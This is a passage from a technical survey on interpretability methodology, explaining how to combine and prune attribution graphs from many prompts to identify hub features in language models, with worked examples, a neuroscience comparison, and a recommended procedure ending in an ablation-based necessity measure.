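| Common | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ERA ranks the common target first because it averages over all positions, including those where the target is inactive. TWERA ranks the rare target first because the source is active whenever that target is. Both remove the unrelated target, but they would also remove a target that the source always suppresses.

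Ameisen and colleagues found that many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense when ranked by TWERA. But they also found that many connections with high TWERA values had extremely small virtual weights, so their rank was largely due to co-activation. A feature that is active at almost every position is active alongside almost every target, so it could become a hub in a TWERA graph even if its virtual weights are ordinary. An analyst can test for this by shuffling the virtual weights among pairs of features from the same two layers while keeping the co-activation statistics fixed. If the feature is still a hub after the shuffle, its virtual weights do not explain its rank.

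These graphs have the advantage of not selecting features for their influence on a particular output. They are less suitable for finding features that send information between tokens, because they leave out everything that passes through attention heads.

Restricting the graph to a narrow set of prompts can also reduce interference. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 problems and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable without any adjustment for co-activation. This works well because the problem set is small and complete, which would be hard to achieve for most language tasks.

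### Combining first or measuring first

An analyst can combine the graphs and then measure the result, or measure each graph and then summarise the measurements. The order matters for most measures, but not for strength if the analyst averages absolute weights over all prompts, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages.

Taking the union of several graphs can create a k-core that none of them contains. Five features have ten possible links between them. Suppose the graphs for ten prompts each contain a different one of these links. Their union is a 4-core in which every feature links to all the others. Calling it a core of the model would be misleading, since no prompt's graph links more than two of the five features.

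Averaging can create false paths too. Suppose that on one prompt, feature A supplies all of feature H's input, but H has no influence on the output. On a second prompt, H supplies half of the output's input but gets nothing from A. The averaged graph has a share of 0.5 from A to H and 0.25 from H to the output, so A appears to have an influence of 0.125 through H, even though that influence is zero on both prompts.

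Measuring each graph before combining the results prevents these errors. But ranking tenth puts a node in the middle of a 20-node graph and in the top 1% of a 2,000-node graph, so percentile ranks are easier to compare than raw ranks. Measuring graphs separately also misses properties that only appear across prompts. For example, G has a degree of three on every prompt but 30 different partners in total.

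Summarizing cores one feature at a time can produce a core that appears in none of the original graphs. Suppose that features A, B and C form a triangle on half of the prompts, and D, E and F form one on the other half. Each feature is in a 2-core on half of the prompts, so a rule that keeps features meeting that threshold would put all six in one core. Counting how often each pair of features is in the core together would reveal the two groups.

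### Pruning before or after

Pruning graphs before combining them removes edges that are weak but consistent. Suppose edges that score below 0.006 are pruned. One edge scores 0.005 on all 100 prompts, and another scores 0.02 on ten prompts and zero on the rest. Pruning first deletes the consistent edge from every graph and keeps the occasional one. Averaging the full graphs first gives the consistent edge a score of 0.005 and the occasional edge only 0.002.

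Pruning after combining the graphs is better for finding stable hubs, but it can mean storing a million or more edges for each prompt. An alternative that needs less storage is to prune each graph first, list every feature that survives on at least one prompt, and then take the weights between the listed features from the full graphs. This recovers weak connections between listed features, but it misses features that are weak on every prompt.

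If someone else has already pruned the graphs, a feature missing from a prompt's graph may have been inactive or below the pruning threshold. Counting its influence as zero underestimates its average influence. Leaving that prompt out, as Arora and colleagues do when comparing features, can overestimate the average because only the prompts where the feature had high influence remain.

### Choosing the prompts

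Even if the combining rule is sound, the mix of prompts can determine which feature is the hub. If a feature has 20 links on every geography prompt and none on arithmetic prompts, its average degree is 18 when 90 per cent of the prompts are about geography and 2 when 10 per cent are. Combining graphs within each topic first, then weighting the topics equally, makes the result independent of the number of prompts per topic. The same applies to the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found within a single task.

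*CSP-Atlas* (2026) uses a two-step rule of this kind for a small transformer that writes Python. For each combination of a code structure and a built-in function, it takes 50 versions of a prompt and keeps the neurons active on at least a chosen share of them, which allows for some variation in wording. To find the neurons for a code structure in general, it then keeps only those kept for all 63 built-in functions. It also uses control prompts to identify neurons that respond only to a keyword. Its circuits are sets of active neurons without edges, but the same steps would work for the edges of attribution graphs.

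A node that recurs across very different prompts may be a general-purpose hub, or it may do something routine. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits for all six tasks, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, a common behaviour that need not involve the prompt's content. Across Friedman and Song's 25 edits to different facts, one feature ranked in the top 15 for 12 edits and another for 11. These features could have a broad role in recalling facts, but they could also respond to almost any edit.

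Researchers who want to explain one answer may prefer to ignore such nodes. Ameisen and colleagues suggest excluding features present across a whole family of prompts, such as "this is a math problem", to make the interesting parts of a graph easier to see. Researchers looking for hubs need to keep these features, because they are among the most likely hubs.

### Consensus networks

Brain researchers have a similar problem when they combine scans from many people into one group network. They often keep a connection if it appears in at least a set share of people, such as half. But scans detect long connections less reliably than short ones, so a single cut-off tends to leave too few long connections. Some researchers therefore choose the most common connections within each range of lengths, so that the group network has about as many connections of each length as the average person's network.

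A single cut-off could cause a comparable bias in an attribution graph, even though the graph has no physical distances. Edges within a token position depend on fixed virtual weights, whereas edges between positions also depend on attention patterns, which change with the prompt. A consensus rule will therefore probably favour edges within a position. An analyst could apply the rule separately to the two types of edge, and to edges that cross different numbers of layers.

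Nearly everyone has the same brain regions, so it makes sense to measure a connection's reliability by the share of people who have it. A feature may be active on only a few prompts, and two features can be connected only when both are active. If two features are both active on five of 100 prompts and connected on four of those, the connection is present on 4 per cent of all prompts but 80 per cent of the prompts where it was possible. The second figure describes the connection's reliability better, provided it is based on enough prompts.

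A consensus network may still not match the graph of any single prompt. An analyst who needs an actual graph can use the one that is most similar, on average, to all the others. Any core found in that graph exists on at least one prompt, but this approach discards most of the data.

How often an edge appears is also a poor guide to its effect. Parekh found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the share of pruning settings an edge survived and the approximate effect of ablating it. That result compares different settings on the same prompt, but there is no obvious reason to expect frequency across prompts to work much better.

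### A recommended procedure

No study has tested a complete method for finding hubs across many attribution graphs. The evidence so far supports the following procedure:

1. **Fix the prompt population.** Define the tasks, topics and prompt lengths before making any graphs, and decide how much weight each group of prompts will have. Use the same transcoder and extraction method throughout. Li and Subramani found that circuits from two different methods for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits from one method for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.
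2. **Match the nodes.** Merge token positions and match by feature first. Then group the features using their responses to a common set of prompts and repeat the analysis. If a hub appears only after grouping, report which features the group contains.
3. **Measure both ways.** Compute each measure on the combined graph and on the individual graphs. For a hub, report the number of distinct partners, the average number per prompt and the share of prompts on which it is active. For a core, report how many prompts contain the whole core.
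4. **Resample the prompts.** Draw new samples with replacement, repeat the whole analysis and record the range of each candidate's rank. If the prompts include many paraphrases of the same question, resample questions instead of individual prompts, since 100 paraphrases of one question say little about other questions.
5. **Ablate the candidate hubs.** Use prompts that played no part in choosing the candidates. Compare the damage with that from removing the same number of other nodes of the same type, from the same layers and with similar activity.

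For the last step, Li and Subramani's measure of necessity is useful:

necessity = (accuracy without the control nodes − accuracy without the hubs) / accuracy of the full model

If the full model is right 90 per cent of the time, 85 per cent with the control nodes removed and 40 per cent with the hubs removed, the hubs' necessity is (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.90, or 0.5. Repeating the test on other tasks shows whether the hubs are general-purpose or task-specific. Removing general-purpose hubs should cause similar damage on many tasks, rather than mainly on one.
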